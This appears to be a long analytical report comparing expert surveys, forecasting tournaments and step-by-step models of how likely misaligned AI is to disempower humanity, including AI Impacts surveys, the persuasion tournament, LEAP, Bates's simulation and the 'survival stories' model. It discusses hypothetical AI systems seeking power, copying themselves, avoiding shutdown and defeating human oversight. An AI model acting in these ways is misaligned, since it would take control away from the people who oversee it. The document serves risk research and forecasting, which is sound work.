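Events may never show whether the 5 percent was right. The forecast assumes that the first four premises are true, and the panel's medians imply only about a 10 percent chance of that by 2070. If misaligned AI caused a trillion dollars of damage but people kept control, that outcome would have been 95 percent likely by the panel's estimate and 60 percent likely by Carlsmith's. It would favour the panel by about 1.6 to 1 (0.95 / 0.60), too little to settle the disagreement. If humanity permanently lost control, the outcome would favour Carlsmith by 8 to 1, but that evidence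 would come too late for anyone to use.

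## Tournaments and surveys that ask about the outcome directly

Carlsmith, his reviewers and the Good Judgment panel estimated the steps of the argument one at a time. Most large surveys and tournaments instead ask a single question, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. Many more people have answered these questions, nearly 2,800 in one survey. But a single answer, such as 5 percent, doesn't separate the chance that anyone deploys a dangerous system from the chance that people then fail to stop it.

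### From an overall figure to a conditional one

Suppose a respondent puts the overall chance of permanent disempowerment by AI at 5 percent and thinks it could happen only if someone deploys a practically misaligned system. Then:

P(disempowerment given deployment) = P(disempowerment) / P(deployment)

Her conditional figure is 25 percent (0.05 / 0.20) if she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that someone deploys such a system, and 10 percent (0.05 / 0.50) if she thinks the chance is 50 percent. The table gives the conditional figure for several combinations.

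| Chance of misaligned deployment | Overall 1% | Overall 5% | Overall 10% | Overall 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 100% | impossible |
| 20% | 5% | 25% | 50% | impossible |
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 80% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 31% |

A survey that asks only for the overall probability can't show how likely respondents think the disempowerment step is, because different estimates for the individual steps can produce the same overall figure. For example, Wallace and Anonymous 1 both put the overall risk at about 2 percent, but Wallace gave 71 percent for the last two steps combined and Anonymous 1 gave 9 percent.

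The division also assumes that misaligned deployment is the only route to the outcome. If 2 of the respondent's 5 percentage points cover the chance that people use AI as a weapon, she should divide only the other 3 by the 20 percent chance of deployment, which gives a conditional probability of 15 percent instead of 25. To estimate the probability in Carlsmith's fifth premise, she would also have to divide by the chance that the deployed systems do a trillion dollars of damage.

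An overall figure does set a lower limit on the conditional figure. Once other routes are set aside, the conditional figure is the overall figure divided by the probability of the condition, so it must be at least as high. Someone who gives misaligned AI a 25 percent chance of disempowering humanity cannot consistently believe that correction would work nine times out of ten. A low overall figure sets no useful upper limit, because the respondent may doubt that anyone will deploy a misaligned system.

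### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that in the first two surveys, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer to a similar question in another survey was 2 percent.

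"Extremely bad" could describe many outcomes, so later questions were more specific. The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version asked for the probability that this happens within 100 years, and a third for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered one question about extinction and another about extremely bad outcomes.

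| Survey | Respondents | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% for an extremely bad outcome |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% for an extremely bad outcome |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment; 10% in the version about inability to control AI |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment |

The version about control is the closest to Carlsmith's argument because it leaves out most cases in which people deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe. Any extinction caused by losing control of AI is also caused by AI advances, so the probability for this version should be no higher than for the general one, but its median in 2023 was twice as high.

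Different researchers answered the two versions, so no individual had to be inconsistent. Still, the result looks like the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed event more likely than a broader event that includes it. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to picture. The wording greatly affects estimates derived from the answers. If the chance of misaligned deployment is 50 percent, the general version implies a 10 percent chance of the outcome given such deployment, and the version about control implies 20 percent.

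Press coverage often failed to distinguish extinction from disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of January 2024 as variations on one claim, that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The researchers had answered a broader question, which also covered futures where people survive but are disempowered. The question might also cover rule by a human dictator using AI, which Carlsmith's premise excludes.

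#### The rise from 5 to 10 percent

AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent for the general version of the question. Across all three versions, which drew 1,489 answers, 51 percent of researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

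The median had doubled in about a year, but opinion may have moved much less. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when a small share of respondents change their minds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, found that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. The 51 percent from December 2024 is at the top of that range. Each survey also draws a new sample, so some of the change could come from differences in who answered.

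Even a real doubling of the overall estimate could come from different changes of mind. Two researchers might both start with a 20 percent chance that misaligned AI is deployed and a 25 percent chance that correction then fails, which gives 5 percent overall. If the first raises the chance of deployment to 40 percent and the second raises the chance that correction fails to 50 percent, both reach 10 percent, but only the second has changed their view of the disempowerment step.

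Some evidence suggests that researchers had changed their views about the earlier steps. Portfolio reports that the date by which they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 in the 2023 survey to 2042 in the next one. High-level machine intelligence means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its earlier arrival would not necessarily raise a probability with no deadline, but it leaves less time for work on alignment. It also leaves less time to prepare a response to failures, so it could affect the disempowerment step too.

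The spread of answers is at least as informative as the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles from December 2024 as 1, 10 and 25 percent, and takes them as a sign that the field can't agree on anything. If the researchers at all three quartiles thought misaligned deployment had a 50 percent chance, their estimates conditional on it would be 2, 20 and 50 percent. But their views on deployment presumably differ too, so their conditional estimates could be much closer together or even further apart.

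#### How far to trust the answers

The same survey shows how strongly wording can affect a forecast. The date for even odds was 2042 when AI Impacts asked when machines could do every task, but 2098 when it asked when they could automate every occupation. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey are not sure why the answers are 56 years apart. If researchers' answers to two similar questions about their own field can differ by that much, small differences between their answers about extinction don't deserve much weight.

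Most of the people whom AI Impacts invited did not respond. For the latest survey it wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to spend time on such a survey. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered how much this could matter in the discussion below *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). He started from the roughly 40 percent of respondents in 2023 who gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something similarly bad, and asked what would follow if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond. The true share would then be:

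(40 / 3) / (40 / 3 + 60) ≈ 18 percent

Even after that large correction, nearly one researcher in five would still give a figure of 10 percent or more. In the 2023 survey, most of the groups that could be compared responded at similar rates. This eases concern about bias by seniority or country, for example, but it doesn't show whether worried and unworried researchers responded equally often.

The sample probably also includes too few people from the companies that build the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its names. In 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, released twelve video interviews that include current and former employees of such companies. According to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who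 has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent. Nanda, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, puts it at 10 percent or more and calls that an absurdly high number. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews can't correct the survey's averages.

Researchers seldom bring up extinction when nobody asks them about it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey with open-ended questions. The thousands of written answers, which were sorted by hand, mostly raised more immediate and more social concerns. Portfolio says that only 3 percent of more than 4,000 researchers in a survey of this kind named existential risk as their main worry. This result is consistent with the 10 percent median, because someone can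 think extinction has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about harms that are already happening. But it suggests that many respondents to the AI Impacts surveys had not thought much about extinction before they gave it a probability.

Having published on machine learning is better evidence of good judgement about the early steps than about disempowerment, which depends more on how governments and companies respond.

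### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had far fewer participants than the AI Impacts surveys but required much more of them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on particular risks. Participants worked in teams and could win money for accurate forecasts. *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the experts were meant to supply knowledge and the superforecasters judgement, and that the two groups were then expected to agree, but on most risks they still disagreed.

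The experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* puts the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent for the experts and 0.38 percent for the superforecasters.

Neither figure is an estimate of disempowerment, but both limit which other beliefs a forecaster can consistently hold. A superforecaster who gave the median answer of 0.38 percent, and who thought a misaligned deployment had a 25 percent chance of ending in extinction, would have to put the chance of such a deployment by 2100 at about 1.5 percent (0.38 / 0.25). For an expert with the median answer, the matching figure would be 12 percent. If the superforecaster thought deployment was more likely than 1.5 percent, she must have put the chance of extinction after deployment below 25 percent, perhaps because she trusted people to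 regain control or expected them to survive without it.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But both groups underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that the superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts did. Language models scored much higher than participants had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent probability to the AI outcomes that occurred, while the experts had given 24.6 percent.

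This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, but it mainly concerns how soon powerful systems arrive. If they gave a low figure only because they expected slow progress, superforecasters who expected powerful AI this century should have given a much higher one. The institute's next study included a group with that expectation.

### Bringing worried and sceptical forecasters together

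In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI and asked them to work out why. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

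At the start of the project, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. By the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that many participants didn't attribute their changes to anything they had heard during the project. It also found moderate evidence that the disagreement wasn't due to laziness or misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

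Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88 percent. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the medians imply these conditional figures:

Sceptics: 0.12 / 0.90 ≈ 0.13 percent

Concerned group: 20 / 0.88 ≈ 23 percent

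So almost the whole gap comes from what people expected to happen once powerful AI exists. These are still not figures for disempowerment given misaligned deployment, because powerful AI might be well aligned. The institute identifies four long-term disagreements behind the gap:

- how long AI will take to become far more capable than people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
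- whether killing every living person would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers

The last two reasons bear directly on correction and disempowerment. The second concerns the earlier steps, and the first affects both. The sceptics had several reasons for a low figure, and the study's medians don't show how much of it comes from confidence in correction.

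#### The outcome they were forecasting

This study's definition of existential catastrophe was unusually narrow. Apart from extinction, it covered only collapses that would begin before 2100 and last at least a million years, with either a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year or a population below 1 million. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people living comfortably would not count. One reader objected that the definition captured only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from AI takeover, because they saw no reason for the economy or the population to fall so far. Someone with that view who saw a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI takeover would answer 5 percent.

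#### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would most change their estimates and would mostly be known by 2030. The concerned group's highest-ranked cruxes tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. The sceptics had usually found theoretical arguments unpersuasive, but said they would respond to real demonstrations of the dangers those arguments describe.

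The 0.12 percent is a sceptic's overall estimate, whereas Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns a world where harmful power-seeking has already happened. If a demonstration of such power-seeking would make her noticeably more worried, her estimate for that world is higher than her overall one. Quoting 0.12 percent as her answer to the disempowerment step would therefore overstate her confidence that the power-seeking would be corrected.

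One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the answer was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. That figure is an average over both possible answers, so a sceptic could still change their mind substantially after a result they had considered unlikely. Economic effects and most measures of AI progress were poor cruxes, although people often discuss them.

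#### Longer horizons

The groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, very low well-being and large falls in population. The median sceptic gave these outcomes a combined chance of 30 percent, and the median concerned participant gave them 40 percent. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years.

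The participants also estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median estimate was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, so even the typical sceptic expected this to happen eventually. These dates are not forecasts of disempowerment, because humans could give up that role voluntarily. The sceptics doubted a rapid catastrophe partly because they assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from a comparison with the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

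The 30 percent and 40 percent figures don't show whether people could correct a slow loss of control, and they include outcomes with no loss of control.

#### Forecasts that assume a warning event

The institute also ran a study of "conditional trees", which came closer to asking about a late step. Researchers wrote 75 forecasting questions based on interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answers would change their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. On average, the interview-based questions that would resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

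An invented example shows how the method works for a warning event. A forecaster puts extinction from AI at 1 percent. She thinks there is a 5 percent chance that by 2030 an AI system makes a serious attempt to take power and people stop it. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 10 percent. To be consistent, her estimate if it doesn't happen, *x*, must satisfy:

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × *x* = 1

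This gives about 0.5 percent. The question is informative because one answer would multiply her estimate by ten.

Her 10 percent and an estimate for the disempowerment step both assume that a misaligned system has already sought power, but they are estimates of different things. From the failed attempt, she learns that AI systems will seek power, which should make her more worried, but also that people can stop at least one of them. Most of her 10 percent would also come from the risk posed by later, more capable systems, and the study's question was about extinction, not disempowerment.

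### Questions about large disasters

Two studies from 2026 asked experts about disasters well short of permanent disempowerment. The first, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Many of the paper's authors were also respondents. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk for the five years to late 2030. Between rounds they saw each other's ratings and reasons and could change their answers, a procedure known as the Delphi method.

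The threshold for a catastrophe was much lower than in the other studies. An event counted if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars of losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. The financial threshold was a tenth of Carlsmith's trillion dollars, and the harm did not have to be permanent.

The experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations carried on as they were (95 percent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4 percent). This category includes AI that can deceive people, design weapons or copy itself. The harm can come from malicious people or accidents as well as from misaligned systems, so the 21.5 percent is not an estimate for loss of control.

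A separate item, on AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes, fits loss of control better. According to the study's summary, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe in a scenario with practical safety measures, but only five of them more than 10 percent. AI pursuing its own goals was not among the five, so the experts must have put it between 5 and 10 percent. That range is closer to an easier version of Carlsmith's high-impact failures premise, without the assumption that alignment is hard, than to an estimate of disempowerment.

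The Delphi figures also look high when taken together. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be at least 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies, and that experts may have imagined very different harms at the same level of severity.

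The second study is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event occurs at all, there is a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. For the experts, that implies a chance of about 16 percent by 2031, which is less than the Delphi panel gave to dangerous capabilities alone, although LEAP's threshold for deaths is far lower. The comparison is rough because the Delphi study counts intangible harm and reports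 means, which a few high answers can pull up.

LEAP also asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's population dies within five years. The answers depended on how fast AI had progressed by 2030:

| Median expert's forecast of the catastrophe | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

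In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt, as Carlsmith had argued.

These answers allow a rough estimate of how often a serious AI accident would lead to something far worse. Any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would also meet the threshold of 50 deaths. If the experts' overall forecast for 2050 is somewhere between their slow and rapid ones, the chance of the catastrophe given at least one smaller event is between:

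1 / 62 ≈ 2 percent and 5 / 62 ≈ 8 percent

This estimate has the same structure as the disempowerment step, but it starts from much less than a trillion dollars of damage, so it should be lower. The experts also most often expected the smaller event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which requires a misaligned system that seeks power. People could also remain in control after losing a tenth of the population.

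The forecasters disagreed about whether warning events would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe of that size. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models. It is some evidence that governments will act against a company's product, but not that they could remove a system that resists.

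## Other models that break the risk into steps

Authors outside Open Philanthropy's review process have also divided the argument for AI catastrophe into steps. Some gave each step a probability, while others only described the sequence. Estimates for the late step, the chance that misaligned AI goes on to disempower or destroy humanity, range from 10 to 90 percent. They differ partly because the authors disagree about whether people could stop such a system, and partly because they make different assumptions about what has already gone wrong by that point.

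### A survey based on Carlsmith's premises

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes for essays that would change its views on AI. The fund's central estimate was a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if people invent AGI. One entrant, the health economist Bates, thought that people who estimate AI risk were handling their uncertainty badly. Bates's essay, *Dissolving AI Risk*, kept the structure of Carlsmith's argument but used new probabilities from 42 people on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten, where AI risk is a common subject. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

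The questions assumed that someone had invented AGI, and they set no deadline for the catastrophe. Bates also added a step to exclude cases where a person orders the AI to do something catastrophic. These were the average answers:

| Step, given the earlier ones | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
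| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| *Product of the steps* | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| *Overall risk, asked directly* | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The survey's 57 percent for disempowerment is well above Carlsmith's 40, even though its condition is weaker. Carlsmith's figure applies once misaligned systems have done about a trillion dollars of damage, while Bates asked about a system that only has the power to do a lot of damage. With the preceding step included, the survey gives 48.5 percent (0.851 × 0.570), against Carlsmith's 26. The survey's lack of a deadline explains some of the gap, and the choice of respondents probably explains some too, since people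 who spend time on these forums are more likely than most to worry about AI.

Experts and non-experts gave similar answers to every question except the one about disempowerment, where the averages in the table imply about 76 percent for the experts and 48 percent for the 28 non-experts. Bates suggests that less worried people see AI as they see research on viruses. They expect that somebody will eventually do something stupid and cause an outbreak, but that somebody else will then invent a vaccine. On this reading, both groups expect something to go wrong with AI, but the experts are much less confident that somebody will fix it. This is Bates's interpretation, because the survey mainly collected probabilities rather than reasons.

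Bates says that this step drives almost all of the difference between the experts' overall result and the full sample's, but it accounts for only roughly two-thirds. If the experts had given 57 percent for disempowerment and kept their other answers, their product would have been about 22 percent instead of 29.6. It is also unclear whether expertise raises people's estimates, since, as Bates points out, people who already find AI frightening are more likely to study it and call themselves experts.

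Bates lists most of the survey's other weaknesses. Respondents understood "alignment" in different ways, and only some allowed for the chance that another disaster would end the world first. The form did not let respondents give a range, though several wanted to. The model also treats AGI as a single system. Bates says this badly misdescribes the problem if containing one AGI does nothing to contain the next. Lifland had made a similar complaint about Carlsmith's premises.

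### Replacing each figure with a distribution

The main purpose of the essay was to show what happens when a forecaster takes the disagreement behind each average seriously. Bates borrowed a method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens when plausible estimates imply that there should be many. The method works like this:

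1. Gather every respondent's answer for each step.
2. Pick one answer at random for each step, so that a single run may combine the views of six people.
3. Multiply the answers to get the risk in one simulated "world".
4. Repeat this thousands of times and look at the spread of results.

Bates ran the model 5,000 times. The risk of catastrophe was below 3 percent in about half of the runs and 50 percent or more in about 5 percent of them. The essay's headline figure was 1.6 percent, less than a tenth of the 18.7 percent that comes from multiplying the average probabilities of the steps.

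A smaller example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps. For each step, half of the forecasters say 90 percent and half say 10 percent, so the average is 50 percent. Multiplying the four averages gives:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25 percent

Now draw one answer at random for each step and do this for 1,600 worlds. On average, the results would be:

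| Steps that draw 90% | Number of worlds | Risk in each world | Expected catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 65.61% | 65.6 |
| 3 | 400 | 7.29% | 29.2 |
| 2 | 600 | 0.81% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 400 | 0.09% | 0.4 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.0 |
| *Total* | 1,600 | | 100 |

The median world has a risk of only 0.81 percent, and more than two-thirds of the worlds are below 1 percent. The 1,600 worlds still have 100 catastrophes in total, so the mean risk remains 6.25 percent. The mean is much higher than the median because about two-thirds of the catastrophes happen in the 100 worst worlds.

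The median falls because low answers have more effect than high ones. Changing a step from 50 to 10 percent divides the product by five, but changing it from 50 to 90 percent multiplies the product by only 1.8. One low answer is enough to make a world fairly safe, so a dangerous world needs high answers at nearly every step. The mean stays the same because the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages.

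The more people disagree, the further the median falls. If half of the forecasters said 60 percent and half said 40, the mean would again be 6.25 percent, but the median would be 5.76. Bates confirmed this by varying each of Carlsmith's own figures by no more than 1 percent in the simulation, which then gave almost the same answer as simple multiplication.

#### Which average to use

Bates's 1.6 percent is the geometric mean of the simulated odds, converted back into a probability, rather than the mean or median of the simulated risks. Calculating it means turning each risk into odds (a risk of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4), averaging the logarithms of the odds, and reversing both steps. In the invented example, this gives about 0.9 percent, close to the median and far below the mean.

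In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, a reader who worked at the FTX Foundation objected that nobody should bet on such a number. One of the reader's examples involves a bet that pays $80 if an event happens and costs $20 if it doesn't. The chance of the event is either 1 percent or 49 percent, and both possibilities are equally likely. The mean is 25 percent, and at that chance the bet gains $5 on average:

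0.25 × 80 − 0.75 × 20 = 5

Anyone who made the bet many times would gain an average of about $5 per bet, so the arithmetic mean is the right one to use. The geometric mean of the odds, equivalent to a probability of about 9 percent, would wrongly imply an average loss of $11.

Bates replied that reducing the distribution to any single number loses the most useful information, its shape. Some forecasters also prefer to combine several people's predictions using the geometric mean of the odds. The reader accepted this use but thought it belonged earlier. A forecaster could combine the experts' answers for each step this way, then simulate the remaining uncertainty and act on the mean of the results.

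The reader has the better argument about the headline. For someone who doesn't know which world they are in, the chance of a catastrophe is the mean across the possible worlds. The simulation therefore gives a person who believed the survey's 18.7 percent no reason to move to 1.6 percent.

The reported means are also inconsistent. The reader quoted a mean of 9.65 percent from the simulation, while the essay elsewhere describes the simple average as perhaps around 15 percent. If the draws were independent, as the method requires, the mean should have been very close to 18.7 percent, and chance could not produce so large a difference over 5,000 runs. The cause is unclear, so the exact shares of safe and dangerous worlds may be inaccurate.

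#### When the answers are related

Drawing each answer separately assumes that a person's view of one step has nothing to do with their view of the others. Bates admits that the method is very sensitive to this. Carlsmith had noted the same weakness in his own random draws. In the invented example, suppose that half of the forecasters say 90 percent for all four steps and the other half say 10 percent for all four. Every step still has an average of 50 percent, but the mean risk is now:

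(65.61 + 0.01) / 2 ≈ 33 percent

That is five times the result with independent draws. The survey respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2 percent, higher than the 18.7 percent from multiplying the averages. This difference is some evidence that pessimistic answers tended to come from the same people, though inconsistent answers could also produce it.

#### What the simulation says about disempowerment

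The survey's average for the disempowerment step is 57 percent both before and after the simulation. The headline figure of 1.6 percent is low because of how Bates summarised the overall risk, and it is not evidence that the respondents expected people to contain a misaligned AI.

Bates sorted the simulated worlds into safe ones, with a risk below 3 percent, and dangerous ones, with a risk above 35 percent, then looked for the questions whose answers best separated the two groups. The two most informative were whether AI would scale up to disempower humanity and whether someone would deliberately give it a catastrophic task. Bates recommended that funders pay for research on containment, and suggested that at least a 60 percent chance of containment would make a safe world very likely.

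Part of this result follows from the arithmetic. The overall risk cannot exceed the lowest figure among the steps, so no world with a disempowerment figure below 35 percent could count as dangerous. The same is true of every other step. Disempowerment stands out because the respondents disagreed about it so much. That disagreement is a fair reason to study it, but it is not evidence that research could settle the question.

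The simulated worlds can also mislead people about what to do. The reader from the FTX Foundation described a 10 percent risk as a draw from a set of urns. An even chance of a 1 percent risk and a 19 percent risk, and a 10 percent chance of near-certain disaster with near-certain safety otherwise, both give about a 10 percent risk overall. Whether the difference matters for policy depends on which part of the draw people can influence. If some worlds are dangerous because containment research went badly, funding that research could make a safer world more likely.

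### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the argument around and ask how humanity might survive. These philosophers start from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each of their four "survival stories" is a way for one of these premises to be false:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
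- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some systems do have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Engineers sometimes picture safety measures as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so that an accident happens only if the holes line up. Similarly, humanity is destroyed in this model only if all four layers fail. The late step is the failure of oversight, given that the other three layers have failed.

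Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with several imaginary forecasters. Their paper lists the chance that each layer works, which the table below converts to the chance that it fails.

| Imaginary forecaster | Technical plateau fails | Cultural plateau fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
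| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |

The 10 to 90 percent for oversight is therefore a set of examples, and the paper's authors don't choose among them. They do reject the strong optimist's view, and they conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". (They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer between a 5 and a 25 percent chance of working, and put the resulting risk at roughly 24 to 81 percent. The lower end should be 32 percent, since 24 is the result for five layers.)

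They argue for 5 percent on the grounds that a lower estimate requires a lot of confidence that humanity will survive. If there is at most an 80 percent chance that one of the plateaus saves humanity, extremely powerful AI has at least a 20 percent chance of arriving. The overall risk is then below 5 percent only if alignment or oversight would succeed more than 75 percent of the time.

Someone could accept or reject the 5 percent claim while holding almost any view about whether people can control a misaligned system. If alignment has a 50 percent chance of working, oversight must fail less than half the time to keep the total risk under 5 percent. If alignment has a 70 percent chance of working, oversight could fail as much as 83 percent of the time.

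Oversight has to be extraordinarily reliable, and increasingly so as AI systems become more powerful, but Cappelen and colleagues argue that there are limits to how reliable safety mechanisms can be. They also consider the next few thousand years, which makes the standard much harder to meet. If oversight had an independent 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, it would have about a 5 percent chance of failing within 50 years and a 63 percent chance within 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A person could therefore be confident that oversight will last until 2070 and still expect it to fail eventually.

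Their definition of destruction is narrower than Carlsmith's disempowerment. It covers extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a world where AI systems hold political control but leave people plenty of freedom in their personal lives. Carlsmith's fifth premise could be true in such a world, so an estimate for disempowerment should be somewhat higher than one for destruction, all else equal.

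The layers also affect one another. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident might frighten the world into a ban, so preventing accidents has a drawback as well as a benefit. They suggest "accident leveraging", which means working to ensure that an accident or near accident leads to a ban on dangerous research. On this view, better oversight of weak systems could make a cultural plateau less likely. Forecasters can still multiply the probabilities if each one takes account of the earlier failures, but they would have to consider why any earlier accidents had not led to a ban.

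Critics have questioned whether powerful AI systems would come into destructive conflict with people. In reply, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humanity could deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself. They add that even nation-states carry a serious risk of causing extinction over thousands of years. Another critic points to failures that build up slowly, as when financial systems lost resilience before a crash and nobody noticed or corrected it. Oversight that looks for systems with destructive goals could miss such failures, because they can happen without any single system having a destructive goal.

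### The blogger's five stages

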